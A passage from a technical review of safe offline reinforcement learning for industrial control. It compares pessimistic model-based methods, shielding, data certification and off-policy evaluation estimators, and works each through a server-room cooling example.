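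MOPO's scores are mixed. On D4RL, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks with fixed records, it scored 23.7 on one dataset for a hopping robot, where imitating the recorded actions scored 111.9. If u were valid and small on the records, such a large shortfall would be hard to explain. On a task that required jumping, with records only of running, MOPO averaged 4,017 points, while the best recorded attempt scored 1,809. Penalties can allow a policy to improve on its records, but they do not reliably stop it from doing worse.

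### Ending the rollout

MOReL, a method by Kidambi and colleagues, replaces the gradual penalty with a cut-off. It classifies every combination of state and action as known or unknown. When a rollout reaches an unknown combination, it moves to an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave and where every step earns a large negative reward.

In theory, a combination is known only if the engineer can guarantee that the model's total variation distance there is at most α. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the model has the right starting states, the score in this pessimistic model then exceeds the true score by at most 2γα/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, that is about 20 points on a scale from −100 to 100. In practice, Kidambi and colleagues train four networks and call a combination unknown if any two predictions differ by more than a chosen threshold. In their experiments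 on simulated robots, the pessimistic score never exceeded the true one by much. This supports the method on those robots, but it does not show that the threshold guarantees any particular α.

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a similar guarantee but defines "known" by the largest disagreement between any two models that fit the data, rather than between the few that were trained. In the aisle with the single logged rule, at 1°C above the setpoint, the three candidate plants predict deviations of 0.3, 1.1 and −1.3°C under the new rule a = −1.2s. These predictions differ by up to 2.4°C, so the theoretical version would stop the rollout. The five trained models all predict about 0.9°C, so the practical version would continue.

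Unlike a hard stop, a penalty also lets a policy accept some risk in exchange for reward. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in letting the policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar conditions. For a plant with a hard temperature limit, this is a drawback because a large enough energy saving can outweigh the penalty.

### MORE's two filters

Zhan and colleagues train DeepThermal, their system for coal-fired boilers, with a method called MORE. MORE checks each simulated step in two ways before the policy learns from it.

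The sensitivity filter adds small random noise to the state and action several times and measures how much the model's prediction varies. MORE discards the step if the variance exceeds a threshold. The density filter estimates how common each remaining step's combination of state and action is in the records, using a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns the distribution of its training data. MORE keeps all of these steps for training but penalizes the reward of those in rare regions. Each filter's threshold is a percentile of the values it computes on the recorded data.

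The filters detect different faults. The neural network that predicted a building's temperature almost without using the heating input would pass a sensitivity test on that input, because changing it barely changes the prediction. A density filter could still flag heating settings that rarely occurred in that weather. It could also flag the new rule in the aisle, because the log contains only one action for each temperature. But density is hard to estimate for a room with 22 settings and dozens of measurements, and a common combination can still have a hidden cause.

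MORE handles safety limits separately, with a second value function that estimates the expected discounted cost. During training, a multiplier on this cost rises while the estimate is above a chosen limit. Because the limit applies to the average cost, a policy can meet it and still overheat the room for an hour every summer.

Pessimism of any kind helps only with situations that the policy can avoid. The policy can avoid untested fan speeds, but not a heatwave or a failed cooling unit. If a failure puts every available action in MOReL's unknown region, all the actions lead to HALT and differ only in the reward for the current step, which is highest when the fans run slowest. A policy trained this way may therefore have learned to slow the fans to save energy during an emergency. Conditions that the policy cannot avoid need tests, physical knowledge or a different controller.

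### No worse than the old controller

*Safe policy improvement* has one main requirement: with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected score must be no more than ζ below that of the logging policy (the old controller). "Safe" here refers only to the score, so if the old controller often overheated the room, the new one may too.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that a tight guarantee requires impractically many records of every combination of state and action. SPIBB, a common practical method, counts how often each combination occurs in the data. Where the count is at or below a threshold, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability for that action. It moves the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value. In the server room, few exact combinations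 of 22 settings would repeat, so SPIBB would mostly copy the operators unless the engineer first grouped similar settings.

Galesloot and colleagues add a *shield*, which removes actions that are too likely to lead to a violation. They build it from the records as follows:

1. Estimate the probability of each possible next state, with an interval around the estimate. The intervals are wide enough that all of them contain the true values with a chosen confidence, 90% in the experiments.
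2. Mark the unsafe states and the target states that the system should reach without passing through an unsafe one.
3. For each action, find the probabilities within the intervals that make a violation most likely, assuming the safest possible choices afterwards.
4. Permit the action only if this worst-case probability of violation is below a threshold θ.

The shield applies throughout training and also corrects the old policy that SPIBB falls back on. With at least the chosen confidence, every action the shield permits also meets the threshold in the real system. The proof requires a finite list of states and knowledge of which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible.

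Narrowing the intervals takes a great deal of data. Suppose an engineer reduces the server room to a coarse table with 10,000 possible transitions. To estimate one transition probability to within 0.01, with 90% confidence across the whole table, the formula that Galesloot and colleagues use requires ln(2/0.00001)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 61,000 rows for that one combination of state and action. The two years of records are enough for only three such combinations. With only a few rows per combination, the interval rules out almost no values, and the shield must rely on the assumed list of possible transitions.

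The threshold θ also doesn't limit the policy's overall risk, because the shield doesn't count risks already taken. Suppose each use of a slow-fan action has a 1% chance of causing a violation, and the safest action afterwards has none. A shield with θ = 20%, the value in three of the four experiments, permits the slow-fan action at every step. A policy that takes it 288 times a day has a 94% chance of a violation that day. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a stronger guarantee for a shield that is also learned from sampled transitions. Under some assumptions, every policy that shield admits is safe for every plant within the learned uncertainty.

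In Galesloot and colleagues' experiments, shielding helped most when data were scarce. They repeated each of four simulated tasks 1,000 times. In the largest, a maze with about 118,000 states and two moving ghosts, the worst 1% of shielded runs scored better on average than the unshielded runs as a whole. On a slippery grid with few records, the shielded policies avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. On randomly generated problems, shielded policies trained on small datasets still had slightly negative average scores, which means some could reach unsafe states.

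### Certifying the training data

Another approach selects safe examples and trains the policy to imitate them. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) starts from recorded runs that have no step-by-step safety scores. People compare short clips and choose the safer one, though in the experiments these comparisons come from the benchmark's own cost function. A neural network learns from the comparisons to score whole runs, and the method keeps the runs that score above a threshold.

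To set the threshold, the method draws 200 runs at random and checks whether each exceeded its cost budget. It then tests the hypothesis that more than 25% of the selected runs are unsafe. For example, if 30 of the 200 fall within the selection, the threshold passes only if at most four of those 30 are unsafe, because a selection just over 25% unsafe would produce four or fewer in under 10% of draws. If even the strictest threshold fails, the method issues no certificate.

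The certificate bounds the share of unsafe runs in the training set, and Haroon and Fleming state that it does not cover the policy. Its guarantee also applies to the procedure as a whole. The procedure has at most a 10% chance of issuing a wrong certificate, but where certificates are rare, most of those issued can be wrong. For a simulated walking robot called Ant, under 1% of draws produced a certificate, and all of them were wrong.

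The policies met their average cost budget on 12 of 15 simulated tasks, but only four of the 15 received a certificate. The other policies came from a cautious selection without one. Three tasks missed the budget:

| Task | Average cost | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 59 | 20 |
| PointButton2 | 28 | 25 |
| PointCircle2 | 87 | 25 |

On PointButton2 and PointCircle2, policies trained to imitate only runs known to be safe also exceeded the budget. For Swimmer, 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, well below the 25% limit, yet the policy's average cost was almost three times the budget. Policies trained by imitation make small errors, which can lead them to states that the safe runs never visited.

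If the server room's two years of records contain no violation, every selection from them is completely safe by this definition, so the certificate would be easy to obtain and almost useless. The certificate is more useful when the records mix good and bad operation, because a later training method can start from the same filtered data. Haroon and Fleming retrained another method on the selections for the four certified tasks, and all 36 resulting policies stayed within budget.

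### Records without violations

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses records that contain few or no violations. It focuses on states that are within the limit but from which a violation is unavoidable. An example is an aisle at 24.8°C with every fan at full speed and the temperature still rising. If the operators switched off some servers just in time, nothing in the recorded row marks that state as dangerous.

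The PROCO method gives a large language model a written description of the safety limit and asks it for a program that marks unsafe states, with extra margin. PROCO checks this program against the safe records and up to 100 unsafe samples. It then uses a learned ensemble to simulate futures from recorded states and keeps those that reach a marked state. It learns from these futures which states lead to unsafe ones, using the worst prediction in the ensemble.

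The main theorem assumes that the true next state is always among the ensemble's predictions, and that a doomed state leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption rarely holds. A weaker version of the theorem allows for model error, but its guarantee weakens as the error and the number of steps to the violation grow. They therefore ask for a cautious program, which shortens the simulation needed to reach a marked state. In the server room the limit is a simple formula, so an engineer could write the program to mark everything above 24°C. The model would then not have to extrapolate as far beyond the records.

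Xue and colleagues removed all violations from the records of 17 simulated tasks. They counted a controller as safe if its violation score averaged no more than 10 per run, although the stated goal was zero. Plain imitation of the remaining data was unsafe on all 17 tasks. The best combination of PROCO with an existing method was safe on 15, but reached 1.15 times the limit on PointButton1 and 2.76 times on PointButton2. Two other combinations were safe on 12 and 8 tasks. In the best combination, adding PROCO reduced the existing method's average reward from 0.50 to 0.14.

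These results are evidence that a learned model can supply warnings that the records lack, but they do not show that the warnings would be right in a plant where nobody has observed the dangerous region.

### Whether the penalty corrects model error

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when the model has no error by replacing the learned model with the simulator that had produced the data. Any penalty for model error is then zero, and according to the theory none should be needed. The table shows scores for MOBILE, a leading method with such a penalty, and for RAVL, the alternative they propose.

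| Robot and dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, perfect model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

With a perfect model, MOBILE lost more than 80% of its score on five of the nine datasets tested.

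The cause is the short rollouts that these methods use to limit accumulated error. Suppose each rollout in the server room covers five steps, and some state at 26°C is reachable only at the fifth. The algorithm uses the estimated value of that final state to estimate the value of the fourth. But it never tries an action in the final state, so it never corrects that state's value. If the value is too high, the policy learns to head for that state, and the error spreads to earlier ones. In a small test problem, Sims and colleagues repaired the training completely by supplying correct values for these *edge-of-reach* states, which made up only 0.4% of the states in training.

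They attribute the earlier successes to penalties for model error suppressing the inflated values by accident. These penalties are usually high far from the records, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. RAVL suppresses the inflated values directly by training several value functions and using the lowest estimate. It performed about as well as the leading methods with learned models, without any penalty for model error.

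A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that u measures the model's error, and an assessor should not accept it instead of directly comparing u with held-out errors. A more accurate model can also produce a worse controller, so an owner who improves the model has to repeat the checks on the policy. One very quick check is to compare the value estimates with the largest possible value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no true value can exceed 100, so a larger estimate proves that the training has gone wrong.

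Sims and colleagues say that the models for these benchmarks are already highly accurate, so the edge-of-reach effect dominates. A plant model fitted to narrow records may suffer from both model error and the edge-of-reach effect, and would then need protection against both.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* questions whether penalties are necessary. Its method, NEUBAY, treats the ensemble members as possible versions of the real system. It trains a policy to do well on average across them, and gives the policy a memory so that it can infer during operation which version it is in. NEUBAY controls inflated values with long rollouts instead of a penalty. With γ = 0.99, the untrained value at the end of a rollout has a weight of 95% after five steps but only 0.6% after 512. NEUBAY typically uses rollouts of 64 to 512 steps. Across 33 datasets,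 it was competitive with the leading pessimistic methods, and it set the best result on seven.

NEUBAY still uses uncertainty to limit rollouts, ending each one when disagreement in the ensemble passes a threshold. The larger concern for a plant is that the policy adapts by trying untested actions. The paper's simplest example has two options, one with a known average payoff of 0.5 and one that nobody has tried. A heavily penalised policy always takes the known option, while NEUBAY's policy tries the other and keeps it if it is better. Trying a poor option a few times does little harm in that game. In a server room, the same behaviour is an experiment on the live plant, which the owner chose offline training to avoid. The results show that penalties are not always necessary for a good average score. An owner who cares about even a single violation still has a reason to restrict untested actions,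 and has to show separately that the restriction works.

### Choosing the strength without a trial

All these methods have a setting for caution, such as MOPO's λ, MOReL's threshold, MORE's percentiles or the shield's θ. The right value depends on how far the error estimate is from the true error, which cannot be determined from the records for actions that nobody took. Researchers usually try several values in the simulator and keep the best, but doing this on a plant would mean running it with the bad values too. The range of good values can be narrow. In the ANYmal D experiments of Li and colleagues, either halving or doubling the penalty weight spoiled the policy.

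*User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler, 2022) points out that evaluating the candidates in a model does not solve this, because an engineer who had a more accurate way to predict a policy's performance should have used it in training. An independent evaluation can still expose mistakes, but it relies on records with the same gaps.

LION lets the plant's operators choose how closely the policy follows the old controller. It trains one policy that takes a setting between 0 and 1 as an extra input. At 0 the policy should imitate the old controller, and at 1 it is trained only to maximise the predicted reward. In between, training weights the predicted reward by the setting and gives the remaining weight to a penalty for the squared difference from the old controller's action. The predicted reward is the lowest prediction from any ensemble member. Training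 draws the setting at random, with about four fifths of the draws within 0.1 of either end, because the extremes are the hardest to learn. LION has no value function, so the edge-of-reach problem does not arise in the same form.

Swazinna and colleagues recommend starting the dial at 0 to confirm that the policy reproduces the familiar behaviour. The operator then raises it in small steps and turns it back if the plant performs worse or behaves strangely. In their tests, which included 16 datasets from a simulated industrial process, performance mostly changed smoothly with the setting. This makes the search easier, but the risk of a violation may not change smoothly. A small turn of the dial could make deviations in an aisle grow instead of dying out.

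The dial makes tuning easier, but its settings have to be tested on the plant itself. Each setting is in effect a different policy. If the owner divides 90 days equally among ten settings, each gets nine days, and nine days without a violation show only, with 95% confidence, that the daily chance of a violation is at most 28%. A setting that works in January may leave too little cooling in reserve in August. *Automatic Trade-off Adaptation in Offline RL* (2023) proposes adjusting the dial automatically, so the operator would no longer judge each step. Under either scheme, the owner should fix in advance the highest permitted setting for each season and load, and lower it when the room enters conditions in which the current setting has not been tested.

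## Estimating from the records how the new controller would behave

An engineer can estimate from the records how a finished policy would perform, without running it on the plant. This is usually called *off-policy evaluation*, because a different policy produced the records. It needs rows that were not used for training, so the owner of the server room might train on one year of records and evaluate on the other.

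### Reweighting recorded sequences

*Importance sampling* treats the records as a biased sample of what the new policy would do and corrects the bias with weights. Suppose that at one server load the operators ran the fans fast in 80 of 100 hours, using 12 kWh an hour, and slowly in the other 20, using 8 kWh an hour. The new policy would run them fast 20% of the time. Each fast hour gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each slow hour a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The estimate of the new policy's energy use is the weighted average, (80 × 0.25 × 12 + 20 × 4 × 8)/100 = 8.8 kWh an hour.

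The same idea works for a sequence of steps. The probability of a sequence is the probability of its first state, times the policy's probability for each action, times the plant's probability for each next state. The plant is the same under both policies, so its probabilities cancel when the engineer divides one by the other. The weight that remains is

w = the product over all steps of π(aₜ|sₜ)/β(aₜ|sₜ),

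where π is the new policy's probability for the recorded action and β is the logging policy's. The estimate is the average of w times the total reward over the recorded sequences. This needs no model of the plant, and it is correct on average if the logging policy sometimes took every action that the new policy might take, and if the state includes everything the operators acted on.

The engineer also has to know the probabilities β. Deng, Shin and colleagues (2026) note in *RoboFQE* that robot datasets rarely contain them, and plant databases rarely do either. The engineer can estimate them by fitting a model to the operators' choices, but any error in the model compounds from step to step.

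### When the old controller was deterministic

Bloor and colleagues point out that most industrial controllers are deterministic, so they always take the same action in the same state. If the new policy would choose a different action, the recorded action has probability zero under that policy, and so does the whole recorded sequence. In the aisle where the log always followed a = −0.4s, the new rule a = −1.2s gives the recorded action only at the setpoint. Every recorded day therefore gets a weight of zero, and the estimated reward and number of violations are both zero, as they would be for a policy that switched every fan off.

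Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that if no score is negative, actions missing from the records can lower the average estimate but not raise it. This error is on the cautious side if the engineer scores each violation-free day as 1, but it makes the policy look safer than it is if each day with a violation scores 1.

Random variation in the operators' choices does not help if the new policy is deterministic and the settings are continuous, because a recorded fan speed will almost never exactly match the one the new policy would choose. The engineer then has to group settings into ranges or evaluate a different policy, made by adding noise to the new one.

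*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in the chiller plants of two commercial buildings. The team, from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, had less than a year of records from a fully deterministic controller, and many settings never changed. A model that predicted well for that controller's actions would not necessarily predict well for the new one's. The team had no accurate simulator, and the plant produced only about 300 new samples a day. They resorted to "unit tests", which compare a model's predicted effect of a small change, such as 0.5°F in a chiller's temperature setpoint, with the effect that engineers expect. The team could use these tests to reject a bad model, but not to estimate how a policy would perform.

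### How the variance grows

Suppose the logging policy varies one fan setting at random, following a normal distribution, and the new policy shifts the average by δ standard deviations. If a recorded action lies z standard deviations from the old average, its weight is exp(δz − δ²/2). These weights average 1, and the average of their squares, the *second moment*, is exp(δ²). For a shift of half a standard deviation, the second moment is exp(0.25), or 1.28.

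If the variations are independent, the second moments multiply. Their product is exp(3), or about 20, over an hour of five-minute steps and exp(72), or about 2 × 10³¹, over a day. Dividing the number of sequences by the second moment gives the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted sequences that would carry about as much information. For the two years, the effective sample size is about 870 for the 17,520 hour-long sequences and practically zero for the 730 day-long ones.

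Over a day, a typical weight is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and only one day in 90,000 has a weight above 1. The weights of the 730 recorded days should average 1 but would usually average less than a millionth, so the estimated violation rate would be almost zero whatever the policy did. An assessor can detect this failure by asking for the average weight. Dividing by the sum of the weights corrects the scale, but one or two days then determine the whole estimate.

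If the policy shifts each of the 22 settings by half a standard deviation, the second moment reaches 5 × 10²⁸ within an hour. It stays below 10 for a day only if the policy shifts each setting by no more than 0.019 standard deviations. If the operators' random variation in fan speed was 4 percentage points, that is a shift of less than 0.1 points.

*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same exponential growth in fields from chemistry to climate science. Importance sampling works best when sequences are short and actions are few and distinct, and *Intra-Option Fitted Q-Evaluation* (2026) uses these conditions in a test designed to favour it. Conditions in a plant that runs continuously are nearly the opposite.

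### Fitted Q evaluation

*Fitted Q evaluation* (FQE) avoids these weights by learning the new policy's value function, Q(s, a), where s is the state, a is the first action and the new policy chooses every later one. The procedure is:

1. Start with Q equal to zero everywhere.
2. For each recorded row, compute the target r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), where s′ is the recorded next state and π(s′) is the action that the new policy would take there.
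3. Fit a new Q to these targets by minimising the squared error.
4. Repeat the last two steps until Q stops changing.
5. Average Q(s, π(s)) over the starting states.

FQE needs neither β nor a dynamics model, and it produces a number even from a deterministic log. That number can be meaningless, because the targets use Q at actions that aren't in the log. Suppose the engineer scores the aisle by its discounted sum of squared deviations from the setpoint, starting 1°C too warm, with γ = 0.99. FQE fits Q as a weighted sum of s², sa and a², starting the weights at zero and adjusting them step by step to fit the targets. For the rule a = −1.2s, it settles at 4.8 for all three candidate plants, because their logs are identical. The true score is 1.1 in the first plant and infinite in the other two, where the deviation grows.

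Hidden causes can also bias FQE. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated learned treatment policies on a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. The effective sample size for importance sampling was 0.21%, which ruled that method out. FQE showed a small gain, with a 95% interval just above zero, but the paper attributes this to confounding, the medical name for hidden causes like the server room's unrecorded job schedule. In about 450 runs, the policies' own value estimates from training were 5 to 131 times the FQE estimate. A controller's own value function is therefore not acceptable evidence of its performance.

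### Doubly robust estimators

A *doubly robust* estimator starts from a model's predictions and uses importance weights to correct them. Its estimate is correct if either the predictions or the weights are right. In the fan example, suppose a model correctly predicts 12 kWh for fast hours but predicts 7 kWh for slow ones, which is 1 kWh too low. Its estimate for the new policy is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 7 = 8.0 kWh. The weighted average of the recorded errors is (80 × 0.25 × 0 + 20 × 4 × 1)/100 = 0.8 kWh, and adding this gives the correct 8.8 kWh. If the predictions had been right and the weights wrong, every error would have been zero, so the estimate would still have been correct.

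For sequences, the estimator works backwards from the last step:

D(t) = V(sₜ) + ρₜ[rₜ + γD(t + 1) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)].

Here V is the predicted value of the state under the new policy, Q is the predicted value of the recorded action, and ρₜ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for that action. An accurate Q keeps the corrections small, but the ratios still multiply from step to step. According to *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), strict confidence intervals are usually too pessimistic, so analysts use normal approximations. These approximate intervals can easily miss the true value when the weights are as skewed as the server room's.

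If the logging controller was deterministic and the new policy disagrees with it, every ratio is zero, so the correction disappears and only the original prediction remains. Analysts may still call the result doubly robust.

### Weighting by visited states

A long-run average can be estimated without multiplying ratios over the whole sequence. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, proposed weighting each state by how often the new policy visits it relative to the logging policy, so the weight no longer grows with the length of the sequence. *DualDICE* (2019) estimates such weights for combinations of state and action without knowing the logging policy.

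The policy would run the fans below 60% speed 40% of the time, but the records show this only 0.2% of the time. If the policy and the records differ in no other way, each slow-fan row gets a weight of 200 and each other row about 0.6. The second moment of the weights is about 80, so the 210,240 rows give an effective sample size of about 2,600. That is far better than getting no usable information from the 730 days, but the 420 slow-fan rows carry 40% of the total weight, and many of them may come from the same few afternoons.

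These ratios are also unknown and have to be learned, which introduces an error that is hard to check. *Average-DICE* (2025) states that all such estimators assume coverage. Because the method discards the order of events, it can estimate how much of the time an aisle is warm, but not the probability that the aisle exceeds the temperature limit at least once in a year.

### Evaluation inside a learned model

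The engineer can also run the new policy in a dynamics model and average the results. Errors still accumulate over each rollout. The engineer should use a different model from the one used to train the policy.

### A lower bound instead of an estimate

An owner who has to decide whether to switch controllers may prefer a guaranteed minimum to a best guess. *High-confidence off-policy evaluation*, the method of Thomas and colleagues, provides one:

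1. Rescale the total reward of each sequence to lie between 0 and 1, and multiply it by the importance weight.
2. Replace every result above a threshold c by c. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the new average is also a lower bound on the old one.
3. Subtract a margin for chance from the average of the n capped results.

With one threshold for all sequences, the bound at confidence 1 − δ is

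average − √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the variance of the capped results and δ now stands for the permitted chance of error. The threshold has to be fixed in advance, so Thomas and colleagues choose it on a twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest.

The cap makes the lower bound much tighter. In a simple simulated driving task with 100,000 sequences of 20 steps, the average weighted reward was 0.191. The largest observed value was about 316, but the largest possible value was about 10^9.4. The capped method gave a 95% lower bound of 0.154. A standard inequality that depends on the largest possible value gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, which is uninformative because the quantity cannot be negative.

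Even so, the method needs a lot of data. Thomas and colleagues also tested it on choosing between two types of advertisement, in a simulator trained on a company's website data. The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per 20-step sequence and the new one about 0.086. It took two million sequences to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. At five minutes a step, that many sequences would take 380 years of server-room operation. The server room also has 22 continuous settings to control, rather than a single choice between two options.

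In the best case for the server room, the new policy would behave exactly like the old one, so that every weight was 1, and all 730 days would pass without a violation. With c = 1, the 95% lower bound on the share of violation-free days would then be 98.8%, which still allows more than four days a year with a violation. Any real change to the policy lowers the bound.

### How well the estimators rank policies

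*STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) compares all these kinds of estimator on five simulated control tasks, three of them with walking or running robots. It also proposes a new estimator of the same name, which uses a diffusion model (a network that turns random noise into realistic samples) to generate short stretches of behaviour, then joins them. The table averages the results over the five tasks. A rank correlation of 1 means the estimator ranked the policies perfectly, and 0 means its ranking had no relation to the true one. The loss is how much worse the top-ranked policy was than the best one, in normalised returns.

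| Estimator | Rank correlation (lowest to highest) | Loss (worst task) |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.19 (−0.60 to 0.57) | 0.25 (0.98) |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.44 (−0.03 to 0.89) | 0.20 (0.36) |
| Doubly robust | 0.41 (−0.48 to 0.72) | 0.12 (0.37) |
| Weighting by visited states | 0.15 (−0.40 to 0.80) | 0.30 (0.85) |
| Learned step-by-step model | 0.57 (0.32 to 0.84) | 0.12 (0.32) |
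| STITCH-OPE | 0.81 (0.63 to 0.96) | 0.04 (0.11) |

The estimated values were less reliable than the rankings. The paper gives the errors as logarithms. If these are natural logarithms, the typical error in normalised returns was about 0.17 for STITCH-OPE, 0.37 for the step-by-step model and 0.72 for FQE. All errors grew with the horizon. On the hopping robot, importance sampling was more accurate than the step-by-step model over 128 steps but less accurate over 1,000.

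Deng and colleagues provide the best recent test on physical equipment. A robot arm stacked blocks under three policies whose true success rates, over 100 attempts per task, were 33%, 58.5% and 81%. None of the 250 recorded attempts came from these policies. A version of FQE that reads camera images was off by 7.5% on average, while three learned video models were off by 10 to 25%. The FQE estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the true rates, compared with 0.44 to 0.68 for the video models. FQE's lead over the best video model is uncertain because the test covered only three policies and the error margins were wide.

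The gap was clearer in simulation. On a chain of five tasks, the policy completed all five in 76% of attempts. FQE estimated 54%, which was 22 percentage points too low, and all three video models estimated 0% because their errors accumulated from one task to the next.

In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, Ariq and Ahmad (2026) got the opposite result on two other simulated robots. They ranked 45 policies per robot with an ensemble that predicts physical measurements, not images. Choosing the ensemble's top-ranked policy lost 0.0004 and 0.069 in normalised return, while choosing FQE's lost 0.19 and 0.13. This result may be more relevant to a server-room model, which also predicts a modest number of measurements, though the ensemble was trained on half a million transitions.

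A model can rank policies correctly despite large errors because only the difference between two policies' errors affects their comparison. If a model undervalues every policy by 10 points, its ranking is still correct. *DT²* (2026) makes the same argument for FQE. On Ariq and Ahmad's walking robot, the best policy actually scored 171, but the highest score in the model was 136.5. The errors stop cancelling when policies visit different states, and a larger pool of candidates gives the engineer more chances to pick a policy that ranks first only because of its error. On that robot, the loss from picking the model's top-ranked policy rose from 0.047 with 8 candidates to 0.083 with 32.

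The ranking can fail completely when the data are less favourable. In *NeoRL* (2021), a benchmark designed to resemble real applications, FQE's first choice scored below the average candidate on all nine tasks. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) found that no method it tested on two Atari games consistently beat a random choice. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that off-policy evaluation "supports policy selection but cannot validate behavior unsupported by logged data". Even its usefulness for selection depends on the records. An owner can reasonably use two different estimators to discard weak candidates, and treat a disagreement between them as a reason for more tests.

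### Violations that are missing from the records

Each of the 210,240 steps has an energy reading, so every step helps to estimate average energy use. But if the records contain no violation, the violation indicator is zero in every row, and all four methods estimate a violation rate of zero for every possible policy. Importance sampling and weighting by visited states both average zeros, whatever the weights. In FQE, every target is zero plus γ times zero, so Q stays at zero. The doubly robust correction is also zero.

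A few recorded violations would not be enough to estimate the violation rate accurately. If days are independent, a 5% chance of at least one violation in a year means a violation on about one day in 7,100. The relative standard error of the estimated rate is one divided by the square root of the expected number of days with a violation. Reducing the error to 50% therefore requires four such days on average, or 78 years of records under the new policy. Reweighting records from another policy usually requires even more data. By contrast, if daily energy use varies by 10%, 100 independent days are enough to estimate its average to within 1%.

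*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of the average, which can reveal a policy that is usually good but occasionally terrible, provided the bad outcomes occur in the data. *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* (2017) chooses the data-collecting policy so that rare, important events happen more often, which reduces the variance of the estimate. This method can't be used when the records are already fixed, and on a plant it would mean deliberately bringing the aisles close to overheating.

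*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) presents an efficient way to search for failures, but the method needs an environment in which to run the policy. For the server room, this would be a learned model or a simulator, and the method would estimate the probability of a violation in that environment. A model can at least predict temperatures above 25°C that nobody recorded. An engineer can also estimate how much margin the policy leaves by measuring something less rare, such as the share of time above 24°C. If the policy spends far more time above 24°C than the old controller, the engineer can reject it without further analysis.

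### Which estimator suits which records

| Estimator | Records it suits | What the result may be cited for |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Short sequences, few distinct settings, random choices with known probabilities | An average over about an hour, if the report gives the effective sample size |
| Fitted Q evaluation | Varied actions in all relevant conditions, with unknown probabilities | Discarding weak candidates, and a rough average of energy use or temperature |
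| Doubly robust | The same as for importance sampling, plus a good value function | An average with an approximate interval, or no more than the original prediction if most weights are zero |
| Weighting by visited states | Long, steady operation that includes every setting the new policy uses | A long-run average, such as energy per day or share of time above 24°C |
| Learned model | Records with setpoint tests or other informative changes | Discarding weak candidates, and the probability of a violation in the model |
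| High-confidence lower bound | Very many short, independent sequences with known probabilities | A minimum average reward at a stated confidence |
| Any of these | Records without a violation | Nothing about how rarely the plant would exceed its limit |

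## Weighing simulation against logged and field data

Records without a violation cannot show how often a new controller would cause one. A simulator can produce temperatures above 25°C, but their value as evidence depends on the source of its room model.

### Three kinds of simulator

A *physics simulator* uses equations for heat and flow, with constants taken from data sheets and drawings. Because it does not depend on the operating records, its predictions can contradict them. Suppose all 11 cooling units stop while the servers draw 600 kW. If the room holds 1,000 m³ of air and nothing else stores heat, the air warms by 0.5°C a second. Floors and equipment slow the warming in a real room, but the calculation still suggests that a controller acting every five minutes cannot be the main protection against a total loss of cooling. The simulator can also be wrong, because data sheets describe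 new equipment and the room may have a fouled coil or a blocked vent.

A *tuned simulator* keeps the equations and adjusts their constants to fit the plant. Chervonyi and colleagues built one for a large commercial cooling plant. Their chiller equation has four adjustable constants, and in their pump and fan equations power rises with the cube of speed. The form of the equations still determines the simulator's predictions at settings nobody recorded. But the size of an effect, such as how strongly a valve cools an aisle, might come from the log and carry its ambiguity, so a tuned simulator is only partly independent of the records.

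A *learned simulator* is a dynamics model fitted only to historical operating data. If the controller was trained on the same data, the simulator adds no information about the system being controlled.

Some simulators fall between these types. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-centre simulator that combines physics with learning. Detailed airflow simulation is often too slow for real-time control, and purely learned models generalise poorly beyond the recorded conditions. One remedy the paper describes is to train a network to minimise the sum of its prediction error and a penalty for breaking physical laws. How independent the network is of the logged data depends on which laws the penalty covers and how much weight it has.

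### Why a score in the training model is not independent evidence

A test can reveal an error only if the error would change the result. The controller that switches the cooling off because its model lacked the job schedule would pass a test in that same model, because the test would also lack the schedule.

The score is also too high on average, even if the model has no overall tendency to flatter policies. Let V(π) be a policy's true score and M(π) its score in the model. Suppose that, averaged over all the sets of records the plant might have produced, M(π) equals V(π) for every fixed policy. The argument then takes three steps:

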